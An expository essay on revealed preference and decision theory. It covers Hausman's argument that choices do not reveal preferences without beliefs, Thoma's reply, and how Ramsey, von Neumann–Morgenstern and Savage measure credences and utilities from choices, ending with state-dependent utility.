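Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. If an observer concludes that Sam likes to eat wasabi by the spoonful, she will probably predict his future meals wrongly. Beck takes this case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma and uses it to present what he calls the argument from belief. To work out what Sam preferred, the observer needs to know what he thought was on the spoon as well as what he chose. If preferences were identical with choices, knowing what he chose would be enough.

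The philosopher Daniel Hausman is the best-known proponent of this argument. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he concluded that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He restates the case in a later textbook chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, with an example from Shakespeare. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, not knowing that she has only drunk a potion that imitates death. He could in fact have eloped with her, so if choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer dying to eloping with Juliet.

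In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz illustrates Hausman's problem with someone who prefers apples to bananas. She may not choose the apple, because she falsely believes it is made of wax.

A behaviourist can reply that in the economist's technical sense of "preference", Romeo does prefer death. Hausman accepts that economists may define their terms as they like, but argues that they don't use "preference" in this sense. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to close, rose sharply. An economist explains the rise by saying that investors prefer higher returns and that the result changed their beliefs about which shares would provide them. But investors choose shares, not returns. The preference that explains the rise is between outcomes, and it stayed the same while their ranking of shares changed.

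In another of Hausman's examples, the gap between acts and outcomes affects a measurement. Researchers in Kenya took data on what people would pay to protect their water sources and calculated from it what they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. The calculation depends on what the parents believe about the causes of diarrhoea. Suppose a family would pay at most 10 dollars for a protected spring, and wants it only to prevent diarrhoea. If the parents expect it to prevent five bouts, then avoiding a bout is worth 2 dollars to them. If they expect it to prevent only one, avoiding that bout is worth 10 dollars.

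Economists can avoid the problem by assuming that agents know exactly what they are choosing, as consumer theory usually does. Hausman replies that economists don't need to mention beliefs that match reality, but those beliefs matter just as much. The assumption is also much harder to make for an investor than for a shopper buying sugar.

The argument shows that "she chose x when y was available" does not *mean* that she values x more than y. It doesn't show that choices can never reveal what someone values. Hausman writes that economists cannot identify either beliefs or preferences from choices without assumptions about the other. That is true of a single choice, or of a few choices like Ann's and Ben's. But he adds in a note that Ramsey showed how to derive both from choices between gambles, given a further assumption.

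Even knowing someone's beliefs may not be enough to infer their preferences from their choices. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes an investor who wants the highest return and believes that a soybean fund will beat a mutual fund of equal risk. She intends to buy the soybean fund but orders the mutual fund by mistake. Or she calmly decides on the soybean fund, but a sudden emotion drives her to buy the mutual fund. In either case, an observer who knew her beliefs and saw only the purchase would infer that she prefers lower returns. These examples extend Hausman's argument, because they add to what an observer has to know besides the choice.

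### Outcomes that a player cannot choose

Hausman thinks the difficulty is especially clear in game theory, where the outcome for each player depends on what the others do. His example is Darcy's first proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose or stay silent. If he proposes, Elizabeth can accept or refuse. Acceptance is the best outcome for him and the worst for her, and refusal is the reverse. Silence is second best for both.

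Elizabeth's refusal reveals that she prefers refusing to accepting. The game also includes Darcy's preference between being accepted and being refused, but no choice of his can reveal it, since he never gets to choose between them. To predict whether he will propose, a theorist also needs to know how likely he thinks she is to accept. Suppose he values acceptance at 10, silence at 6 and refusal at 0. Then he will propose only if his credence that she will accept is above 0.6. His proposal could therefore mean that he is confident of success, or that he has little hope but finds silence almost as painful as refusal.

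The British game theorist Ken Binmore tries to keep the link between payoffs and choices by moving the choices outside the game. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by playing "hawk" than "dove" whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both played dove. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes Binmore's procedure. A theorist asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve had played dove, and what he would do if he knew she had played hawk. If he would play hawk in both cases, the theorist gives hawk the higher payoff in both.

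Lehtinen objects that a player in the game does not know what the other has done, so Binmore is describing a different situation. Within the game, Adam chooses between strategies, not between all the possible outcomes, and observers see only the moves he and Eve make. If both play hawk, for example, nobody sees either of them choose between mutual hawk and mutual dove. Binmore's questions could still provide good evidence of Adam's payoffs, but that evidence comes from choices Adam makes after the theorist has fixed his beliefs by telling him what Eve did.

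Defining a preference as what someone *would* choose does not help either. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. To predict which he would press, we have to know what he believes the buttons do.

### What a bet on blueberries reveals

An observer who doesn't know people's beliefs could assume that those beliefs are accurate. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows how that assumption can hide a preference that a different assumption would reveal.

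In their example, someone watches a fair coin land heads six times in a row. He can then have blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, or the other way round. He chooses blueberries on tails. After six tails in a row, he chooses blueberries on heads. If he has seen no tosses, he is indifferent.

If he believed the coin was fair, each arrangement would offer him an even chance of each fruit. He would be indifferent every time, whichever fruit he liked better, so his taste in fruit could not explain his choices. Köszegi and Rabin suppose instead that he commits the gambler's fallacy, believing that after a run of heads, tails is "due". Say that his credence in tails after six heads is 0.55, and let *b* and *h* be his basic values for blueberries and huckleberries. The expected utility of blueberries on tails, minus that of the reverse arrangement, is

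(0.55*b* + 0.45*h*) − (0.45*b* + 0.55*h*) = 0.1(*b* − *h*).

This is positive only if he likes blueberries better. If he had made the opposite mistake and expected runs to continue, his credence in tails might have been 0.45. The difference would then be −0.1(*b* − *h*), and the same choice would show that he likes huckleberries better.

To find out which mistake he makes, Köszegi and Rabin look at his bets for money. After six heads, they offer him a choice between two bets. One gives him a 0.45 chance of a dollar if the next toss is tails, and the other gives him a 0.55 chance of a dollar if it is heads. If he bets on tails, his credence in tails must be at least 0.55, provided he wants the dollar equally however the coin lands.

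That proviso is an assumption about his values, and it could be false. Perhaps he knows the coin is fair and simply enjoys betting that a run will end, in which case we can't infer his taste in fruit from his choice of fruit. Köszegi and Rabin call such a preference "wacky". They favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is simpler and also makes sense of his behaviour in other settings. That judgement is sensible, but it rests on what people are generally like, which we can't learn from this man's bets on the coin. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge this, and reply that standard revealed preference theory also depends on assumptions that no choice could test.

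### Thoma's reply

Thoma accepts that economists need information about beliefs, but denies that this defeats behaviourism about preference. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that they need only a "limited mentalism", which applies to how they describe an agent's options. Once they have described the options properly, they can still treat a preference as a pattern in choices. Beck quotes the two conditions that she places on a description:

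- **Belief:** it should be consistent with what the agent believes about the nature and consequences of her actions, provided that those beliefs are consistent with one another.
- **Relevance:** it should include any feature she perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present.

Under the belief condition, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream and Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, so neither choice suggests a bizarre preference. The relevance condition determines how much detail the description includes. If a vegetarian would not have ordered the falafel had she thought it contained meat, the description has to say that it is meatless. It need not mention the colour of the plate if that would make no difference to her.

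Hausman responds that on this proposal nobody can observe a choice without information about beliefs. Suppose two diners take the same falafel, but one of them believes it contains lamb. An onlooker sees them do the same thing, but on Thoma's account they have chosen different options. Thoma concedes this by using the phrase "limited mentalism". Francesco Guala, whose objection Beck reports, thinks this concedes too much for a behaviourist, whose aim was to do without psychological concepts. Thoma thinks it leaves the important part of behaviourism intact, because economists still don't have to say anything about the motives behind a choice.

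Schwarz doubts that the belief condition picks out the right descriptions. Suppose you must take one of two cups. You know that one contains water and the other petrol, but you are mistaken about which is which, so you take the petrol. The descriptions "taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" seem consistent with your beliefs, since you know that these are your options. Yet it would be wrong to conclude that you prefer petrol.

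Thoma could answer that her condition applies to each cup separately. You believe that the cup you took contains water, so "taking a cup of petrol" is inconsistent with your beliefs about taking that cup. This seems to deal with the swapped cups, but it requires the observer to know what you believe about each cup.

Schwarz's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose you merely suspect that the apple is wax. You believe neither that it is real nor that it is wax, so neither description fits your beliefs. Your choice will depend on how strong your suspicion is and how bad it would be to take a wax apple. Suppose you value an apple at 10, a banana at 6 and a wax apple at 0, and your credence that the apple is real is 0.7. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so you take it. If you instead value a wax apple at −10, because biting into wax is so unpleasant, the expected utility falls to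 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and you take the banana, even though your credence and your ranking of the three outcomes are the same as before.

### Acts as functions from states to outcomes

The American statistician Leonard Savage had a way of describing options that allows for suspicion. He represented an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The options in the fruit example become:

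| Act | If the apple is real | If the apple is wax |
|---|---|---|
| Take the thing that looks like an apple | An apple | A wax apple |
| Take the banana | A banana | A banana |

An agent's uncertainty then appears in her credences about the states, and the description of the act doesn't have to settle what the fruit is. Schwarz points out that this also covers someone who is convinced that the apple is wax. Her credence in the first state is close to 0, so she takes the banana, but this isn't evidence that she likes bananas better than apples. Schwarz therefore questions whether Hausman's problem can arise in this framework.

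Schwarz still thinks there is a real, related problem. An observer sees only someone's hand closing on a piece of fruit, and we need to explain why that movement corresponds to the top row of the table and not to some other function. Describing it as "taking an apple" doesn't work, because nobody can take an apple in the state where the apple is wax. The description has to make sense in every state the agent considers possible, as "taking the thing that looks like an apple" does.

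The observer needs such a description to exclude functions that don't correspond to any action the agent can take. For example, one function yields an apple if the apple is real and a banana if it is wax. Someone who has to reach for one of the fruits without knowing whether the apple is real cannot perform this function.

In some cases there may be no suitable description. Suppose the agent has a small credence that her arms have just become paralysed. In that state she cannot take the thing that looks like an apple, or anything else, but the state should still count in the expected utility of her choice. Schwarz does not offer a solution.

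So Savage's acts solve the problem with all-or-nothing belief, but the observer still has to know which states the agent distinguishes and what she thinks each act would lead to in each state. Because these are facts about how she sees her situation, behaviourists who adopt Savage's framework need the same sort of limited mentalism that Thoma recommends, with credences added.

### Beck's answer to Thoma

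Beck concentrates on the relevance condition, which says that a description should include the features that would change an agent's choice and leave out others that she is equally aware of. He says the obvious explanation for this is that her preferences depend on some features and not others. The vegetarian, for example, cares about meat but not about plates. But then an economist who applies the condition is using information about what motivates the agent, which Thoma wanted to avoid.

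Beck compares Thoma's proposal with an earlier one by the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, who says a description should include a factor if the agent's preferences can be shown to track it. If both proposals select the same features, economists following either one would look for the same information. Beck concludes that the proposals differ only in terminology, and that Thoma has not found an alternative based on beliefs alone.

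A behaviourist can accept most of this. To find out whether meat matters to the diner, an economist can tell her one day that the falafel is meatless and another day that it contains lamb, and see what she orders. The diner has to believe what she is told, but the economist needs no theory of why she avoids meat. Beck is right that the results are information about her motives. The behaviourist will say that they are also just more choices, and Beck's argument does not show that the behaviourist must describe them as he does. Whether the behaviourist loses anything by refusing depends on whether preferences cause choices, which is a separate dispute.

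Her position makes it harder for her to predict choices. Ben's choice depends on how likely he thinks rain is, so the relevance condition requires the description of his options to include that likelihood. "Taking the umbrella when rain is 60 per cent likely" is then a different option from "taking the umbrella when rain is 40 per cent likely", and his preference for the former over going without implies nothing about the latter. A behaviourist could record what he does at every likelihood from 0 to 100 per cent, and would find that he starts taking the umbrella at 50. But an economist who knew that Ben values carrying an umbrella exactly halfway between getting wet and staying dry with nothing to carry could have predicted all of these choices.

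## How can credences and basic values be measured from preferences?

We can't infer Ann's and Ben's credences or basic values from their umbrella choices, but we could infer both if they ranked enough gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method is the simplest because it measures only utilities and uses lotteries with known chances. Ramsey's method measures credences and utilities together, without known chances. Savage proved the best-known result of this kind in 1954.

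### Utilities from lotteries

Suppose the café customer ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk. The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventional, so an observer can give milk a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. To find the utility of coffee, the observer offers her a choice between a coffee and a lottery that gives her tea with a stated chance and milk otherwise. She takes the coffee when the chance of tea is 50 per cent, takes the lottery when it is 90 per cent, and is indifferent when it is 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, the lottery's expected utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so coffee also has a utility of 0.75.

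The method also works for drinks outside this range. Suppose she likes cold soup less than milk, and is indifferent between milk and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of tea and a 20 per cent chance of soup. Then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (utility of soup) = 0, so soup has utility −4.

These calculations assume that she ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she does so, for some assignment of utilities, exactly when her preferences meet the following conditions, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out in a similar form:

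- **Completeness and transitivity:** these now apply to lotteries as well as drinks, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks coffee between tea and milk, some lottery between tea and milk is exactly as good as coffee.
- **Independence:** if she likes one prize at least as much as another, putting it in the other's place in a lottery never makes the lottery worse.
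- **Reduction:** she is indifferent between two lotteries that give the same final prizes with the same overall chances, however many stages each has.

Continuity guarantees that the observer can find a matching lottery. Independence and reduction then let the observer convert any lottery over the three drinks into an equally good lottery between tea and milk. For example, a coin toss might give her coffee on heads and milk on tails. By independence, replacing the coffee with its matching lottery makes no difference to her. By reduction, the result is as good to her as a single lottery with a 37.5 per cent chance of tea and milk otherwise. The chance of tea is the original lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers a higher chance of tea to a lower one, she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

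Continuity fails for someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, to gain 10 dollars. Many people say they are like this, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would probably risk crossing a street to pick up a 10-dollar note they had dropped. Independence is more controversial, because many people's considered choices violate it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method also assumes that her credences match the stated chances. If she suspects that the café has rigged the lottery, her indifference at 75 per cent doesn't show that coffee has utility 0.75. The method finds her utilities by taking her credences as given, so it doesn't help with an act like leaving an umbrella at home, where nobody has stated any chances.

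### Ramsey's method

Ramsey used gambles on ordinary propositions. The observer doesn't need to know in advance how likely the agent thinks any of them is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a version of his method, which for the café customer would go as follows:

1. **Find a proposition that she doesn't care about and believes to degree one half.** Let N be the proposition that the tip jar holds an even number of coins. She doesn't care about N if, whatever else she gets, she is indifferent to whether it is true. Now offer her "tea if N, milk if not" or "milk if N, tea if not". If she is indifferent between these gambles even though she prefers tea to milk, her credence in N must be ½. A higher credence would make the first gamble better, and a lower one would make the second better.
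2. **Find a reward worth one half.** Give milk utility 0 and tea utility 1, then look for a drink that she finds exactly as good as "tea if N, milk if not". Suppose it is lemonade. The gamble's expected utility is ½, so lemonade has utility ½.
3. **Keep halving the gaps.** If she is indifferent between apple juice and "lemonade if N, milk if not", apple juice has utility ¼. If she is indifferent between coffee and "tea if N, lemonade if not", coffee has utility ¾, the same as in the lottery method.
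4. **Solve for her credence in any other proposition.** Let X be the proposition that the next customer will pay in cash. Suppose she is indifferent between apple juice and "tea if X, milk if not". The gamble's expected utility is Cr(X) × 1 + (1 − Cr(X)) × 0, where Cr(X) is her credence in X. Apple juice has utility ¼, so her credence in X is ¼.

The last step doesn't require tea and milk. If she is indifferent between a reward *a* and the gamble "*b* if X, *c* if not", where *b* and *c* have different utilities, then

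Cr(X) = (U(*a*) − U(*c*)) / (U(*b*) − U(*c*)).

This method can tell Ann and Ben apart. Before the forecast, each is offered a gamble that gives a reward worth 1 if it rains and a reward worth 0 if it doesn't. The gamble is worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben, as long as the value of each reward to them doesn't depend on the weather. Halving never gives exactly 0.3, but Ann would prefer the gamble to a reward worth ¼, and would prefer a reward worth 5/16 to the gamble. So her credence in rain must be between 0.25 and 0.3125, and more halving would narrow the range.

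Ramsey listed eight conditions under which his method works but never gave a full proof. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (2017), calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that doesn't require a proposition the agent is neutral about.

### Indifference and unspoiled comparisons

Both methods depend on finding points of indifference, but a person who is indifferent still has to pick something. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, suggests adding a tiny bonus to one option and then to the other. If the person takes whichever option has the bonus, she was probably indifferent. Savage admits that this test is partly circular, since the tester has to know what counts as a tiny bonus for her. But he objects more strongly to asking people to introspect, because he wants decisions between acts to determine preferences, at least in principle.

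Another difficulty is that one choice can change the options in the next. Savage describes a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim from all three, an investigator can't compare the other two by offering him the shower or the beer, because he would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, and that the investigator then draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. This gives the man a reason to rank all three truthfully.

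### Savage's method

Savage's agent ranks acts. Ramsey found utilities first, but Savage starts with credences. He calls a set of states an *event*, and he finds the agent's credences by looking at which events the agent would rather bet on.

In Savage's example, a man is about to open a brown egg and a white egg. Someone offers him a dollar if he names one that turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that the man has no stake in either egg apart from the dollar. If he names the brown egg, Savage concludes that he thinks the brown egg is more likely to be good than the white one.

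This test gives consistent answers only if the man's preferences meet certain conditions. He must have a complete and transitive ranking of acts. The size of the prize must not affect which egg he bets on, so he can't bet on the brown egg for a dollar and the white one for a penny. His preferences must also obey the *sure-thing principle*. Savage illustrates it with a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it even without knowing who will win.

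The formal version of the principle is that when comparing two acts, an agent can ignore any state in which they have the same outcome:

| Act | If the brown egg is good | If the brown egg is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tea | Milk |
| B | Coffee | Milk |
| C | Tea | Cake |
| D | Coffee | Cake |

If he prefers A to B, he must prefer C to D, because each pair differs only when the brown egg is good.

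Savage also requires that learning which state is actual never changes how an agent ranks outcomes. An apparent counterexample is someone who would rather buy a bathing suit than a tennis racket for a picnic, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage replies that this doesn't change how she ranks outcomes. In his sense, outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit.

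Bets on eggs only show which of two events an agent thinks more probable. To get numbers, Savage needs to divide the states very finely, so he suggests imagining a coin that the agent is convinced is fair. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, which she thinks are equally likely. Suppose she would rather bet that the brown egg is good than bet on a set of 768 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 769 sequences than on the egg. Then her credence that the egg is good is between 768/1,024 and 769/1,024, or about 0.75. More tosses narrow the range towards a single number.

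Once the observer knows her credences, he can use bets on the coin as lotteries and find her utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet all his conditions, there is exactly one set of credences and one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, that together give acts expected utilities in the order she ranks them. This uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, other pairs of credences and utilities fit the same ranking.

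### Consistency and a supply of acts

Someone whose preferences run in a circle seems to have made a mistake. Someone who has never come across a coin that she is certain is fair has not. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, separates conditions of these two kinds, calling them "rationality axioms" and "structure axioms". He sorts Savage's main conditions as follows:

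| Condition | Kind |
|---|---|
| The ranking of acts is complete and transitive | Rationality |
| The sure-thing principle | Rationality |
| Learning the state never changes the ranking of outcomes | Rationality |
| The size of the prize doesn't affect which event she bets on | Rationality |
| She is not indifferent between everything | Structure |
| The states divide finely enough | Structure |

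Some philosophers would count completeness as a structural condition, since they don't think rationality requires an agent to have an opinion about every pair of options. Some of Ramsey's conditions are also structural. They guarantee that there is a proposition like N and that there is always a reward halfway between any two others, neither of which has much to do with being rational.

Suppes describes a bread distributor who must order his loaves the night before and sells fewer when it rains:

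| Order | Profit if it rains | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

Suppes's theory requires that for any two acts there is another whose outcome in every state is halfway between theirs, so there must be infinitely many acts. The distributor has only three acts, plus any he can form by tossing a coin between them. Suppes says that the theory doesn't apply to the distributor, and is reluctant to call him irrational for having too few options.

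An observer can still learn something from his order. If he values each dollar equally and ranks the orders by expected profit, he orders 900 loaves when his credence in rain is below about 0.56, 700 when it is above 0.6, and 800 in between. So an order of 900 loaves is consistent with more than half of the possible credences. Giving him more options to choose from would narrow this range.

Savage builds his strongest assumption about which acts there are into his framework, so it isn't in the table. He assumes that the agent ranks every function from states to outcomes, including *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. He uses constant acts to define her ranking of outcomes. She prefers one outcome to another if she prefers the act that guarantees the first to the act that guarantees the second.

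Some constant acts make little sense. In another of Savage's examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. One possible outcome is a six-egg omelette, so Savage's theory must include an act that guarantees one even if the sixth egg is rotten. Suppes can't imagine any behaviour that would show the cook had chosen this act. He thinks a preference involving it is best understood as a direct judgement about outcomes. That is a serious concession, because the theory was supposed to start from decisions between acts, and all of its comparisons between outcomes depend on constant acts.

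Savage's answer to the picnic example makes this problem worse. He included the swim in the description of the outcome so that the ranking of outcomes would stay the same in every state. But his theory then requires an act that guarantees a refreshing swim even at a picnic far from any water. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an internal tension in Savage's theory. Describing outcomes in more detail makes it more plausible that their ranking never changes, but less plausible that an agent can rank every combination of outcomes and states.

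Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids constant acts. His agent ranks propositions that she considers possible, including propositions about what she does. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Jeffrey still needs an unlimited supply of ever more detailed propositions, and he says of one of his conditions that it "is there because we need it". Unlike in Savage's theory, different credences can often fit the same ranking.

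### Applying the rule backwards

All these methods use the expected utility rule to find the credences and utilities that the rule takes as inputs. This looks circular, especially as a reply to the ordinalists, who thought the rule made no sense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that the observer applies the rule backwards, starting with the agent's preferences and working out which credences and utilities would produce them. People measured temperature in a similar way, by assuming that mercury expands as it warms and reading the temperature from the length of the column.

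The method doesn't give an answer for every possible set of preferences, and it would be empty if it did. The café customer was indifferent between apple juice, worth ¼, and "tea if X, milk if not", which implied that her credence in X was ¼. The gamble "lemonade if X, milk if not" should therefore be worth ⅛ to her. Suppose she is instead indifferent between this gamble and a drink whose utility the observer has already measured as 3/16. By the same formula, her credence in X would be ⅜. Her credence can't be both ¼ and ⅜, so no credences and utilities fit all her preferences. A *representation theorem*, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's or Savage's, gives conditions under which an agent's preferences pass every check of this kind.

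Passing the checks does not prove that the numbers describe her state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still gives him his old credences and utilities, which are now wrong.

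*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents Ramsey as defining an agent's credences and utilities as whatever makes sense of her preferences. On this definition, the story about Holmes is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that ruling it out requires a further assumption about how the mind works, which the theorem doesn't supply. They doubt that preferences have a privileged connection to beliefs, because beliefs are also connected to emotions, perception and memory. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. An observer who applied the rule backwards might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous, or that they place little value on staying in the room.

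The story about Holmes is a good objection to treating the theorem as a definition, but a weaker objection to using it for measurement. A mercury thermometer also relies on a law that is not part of the definition of temperature, and it can give a wrong reading if something else moves the mercury. The observer has to assume that the agent's credences and values produce her preferences by the expected utility rule, and that nothing else, such as a fear of cockroaches, interferes. Evidence about people could show that this is false. The observer also has to treat the agent's answers about gambles she has never faced as a guide to her present preferences.

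### Measuring from fewer and noisier choices

Ramsey and Savage imagined an agent who can rank any number of gambles without making a mistake, but economists usually have only a short list of choices, some of them careless. In 2015, Echenique and Saito found a counterpart to Afriat's theorem for purchases of payments that depend on the state of the world. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a finite list of such purchases meets the condition in their theorem exactly when one set of credences and one concave utility function can explain the list.

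For example, suppose a shopper buys tickets that pay a dollar if it rains and tickets that pay a dollar if it doesn't:

| Week | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Her purchases satisfy GARP, because she couldn't have afforded the second week's tickets in the first week, so some ranking of baskets fits them. But in the first week she bought more rain tickets than dry tickets, although rain tickets cost twice as much. If her utility for money is concave, an extra dollar is worth at least as much to her in the weather where she has less, so she must think rain at least twice as likely as a dry day. By the same reasoning, in the second week she must think a dry day at least twice as likely as rain. If her credences didn't change between the weeks, no expected utility explanation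 with concave utility for money fits both purchases.

When one does work, it may be hard to separate the credences from the utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, models an agent who is more likely to choose an option the higher its expected utility, but doesn't always choose the best one. A parameter α sets how strongly differences in expected utility affect her choices. If α is 10, for example, she chooses an option with an expected utility of 0.6 over one with 0.5 about 73 per cent of the time. Helzner simulated agents whose α, credences and utilities were known, then tried to estimate all three from the agents' choices. The estimates of α were good, but those of the credences and utilities were poor, because a mistake in one could compensate for a mistake in the other.

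Helzner then added lotteries with known chances, as von Neumann and Morgenstern would have recommended. With unlimited data, choices among enough sufficiently varied lotteries are guaranteed to reveal the utilities. But for the same total number of choices, adding lotteries narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1 per cent. Even an observer who knows the utilities can recover the credences only if the uncertain options differ in enough ways. A proof that preferences determine credences and utilities therefore doesn't imply that anyone can estimate them from a realistic number of choices.

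Randomness in choices can also be informative, if it comes from what the agent learns before choosing. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Lu about acts whose outcome in each state is a lottery with known chances. If an agent ranks such acts by expected utility, but her credences and tastes vary from one occasion to the next, the frequencies of her choices determine how her credences and tastes vary.

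Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, combine choice frequencies with preferences between whole menus. In their example, a physician expects people to ask afterwards why she didn't choose the treatment that turned out best. Her patients are equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2, and the treatments have these utilities:

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
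| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Before choosing, she sees a report that puts the probability of type 1 at either 0.6 or 0.4. Having the experimental treatment available raises the expected utility of her choice from 6 to 6.5, but it raises the expected gap between her choice and the best treatment in hindsight from 2 to 3.5. If she values a menu at the expected utility of her choice minus K times this gap, she prefers not to have the experimental treatment available when K is above ⅓.

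Her preferences between menus don't determine both K and how much she learns. A physician who has only the report and a K of 0.2 ranks all menus the same way as one with a K of 0.5 who learns the patient's type for certain in a fifth of cases and otherwise sees the report. The second physician cares more about hindsight, but has less to fear from it because she sometimes already knows the patient's type. Their choices from a menu can distinguish them. Suppose each must choose between a treatment worth 8 to any patient and one worth 10 to type 1 and nothing to type 2. The first physician always takes the safe treatment, since the expected value of the risky one is at most 6. The second takes the risky one in a tenth of cases, when she knows the patient is type 1. Cheung and Wang prove that menu preferences and choice frequencies together determine both K and what the agent learns.

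An observer may even be able to recover beliefs that are wrong. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies agents who pay a cost to learn about their options before choosing. In its benchmark case, an economist can identify the cost of attention and part of the utility function without knowing the agents' initial beliefs or assuming that they are accurate. Without knowing those beliefs, the economist can identify only some features of the rest of the utility function. If the economist can identify the whole utility function, the choices also determine the initial beliefs.

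## Why can different credences and values fit the same choices?

Savage's method yields a single set of credences only if each prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Suppose Dora is indifferent between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it stays dry. On Savage's assumption, her credence in rain is ½. But her credence could instead be ¼ if a dollar is worth three times as much to her in the rain, when she needs the bus fare. The lower credence and the higher value cancel out, so an observer can't tell from her bets on the weather which account is true.

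### When a prize is worth more in one state

| | Credence in rain | Value of $1 in rain | Value of $1 if dry | Expected utility of $1 if it rains | Expected utility of $1 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Second account | ¼ | 3 | 1 | ¾ | ¾ |

Economists call the second account a case of *state-dependent utility*. To get from the first account to the second, we multiply the utility of every outcome in the rain by 3 and divide the credence in rain by 3. The credences are now 1/6 and 1/2, which add up to 2/3, so we divide both by 2/3 to get 1/4 and 3/4. The first two changes cancel out, so credence times utility stays the same in each state. The last change multiplies every act's expected utility by 1.5, so Dora ranks all acts in the same order on both accounts.

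*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that the same steps work with any number of states and any positive multipliers. For example, Dora's credence in rain could be 0.9 if a dollar in the rain is worth a ninth as much to her as a dollar on a dry day. If she doesn't care what she receives in some state, she may think that state is impossible, or she may think it is likely but care about nothing in it.

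Her preferences can meet all of Savage's conditions on either account. She prefers more money to less in any weather, so learning the weather never changes how she ranks outcomes. Savage considers only accounts like the first, but this is a convention, because none of her preferences between acts supports it. The convention does no harm if an observer only wants to summarise her choices, but an observer who wants to know how likely she thinks rain is has to treat it as an assumption that might be false.

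In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage with a case in which the value of money clearly depends on what happens. A man's wife needs an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a fair coin. He would rather bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him if she died. Suppose $100 has utility 1 for him if she lives and ⅓ if she dies. The bet on her survival then has an expected utility of ½, and the bet on the coin has one of ⅓. An observer who used Savage's method, which assumes that $100 is worth the same to him either way, would conclude that his credence in her survival is ¾.

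Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but he would live with it until something better came along. He suggested including the wife's fate in the description of the outcome, so that "$100 with his wife alive" and "$100 with his wife dead" are different prizes. His theory then requires strange acts, as it did with the swim at a waterless picnic. For example, one act gives the man $100 and a living wife in the state where she dies. Savage was willing to accept such acts, though he admitted that it might sound grotesque to say he wouldn't mind being hanged if it didn't damage his health or reputation.

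Savage's answer removes the inconsistency from the theory but doesn't help an observer, who can't offer the man a living wife as a prize. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes four types of state-dependent utility problem and sets out a general strategy for identifying beliefs despite them. The strategy works only if the agent has preferences that go beyond choices, and Baccelli argues that any complete solution has the same requirement.

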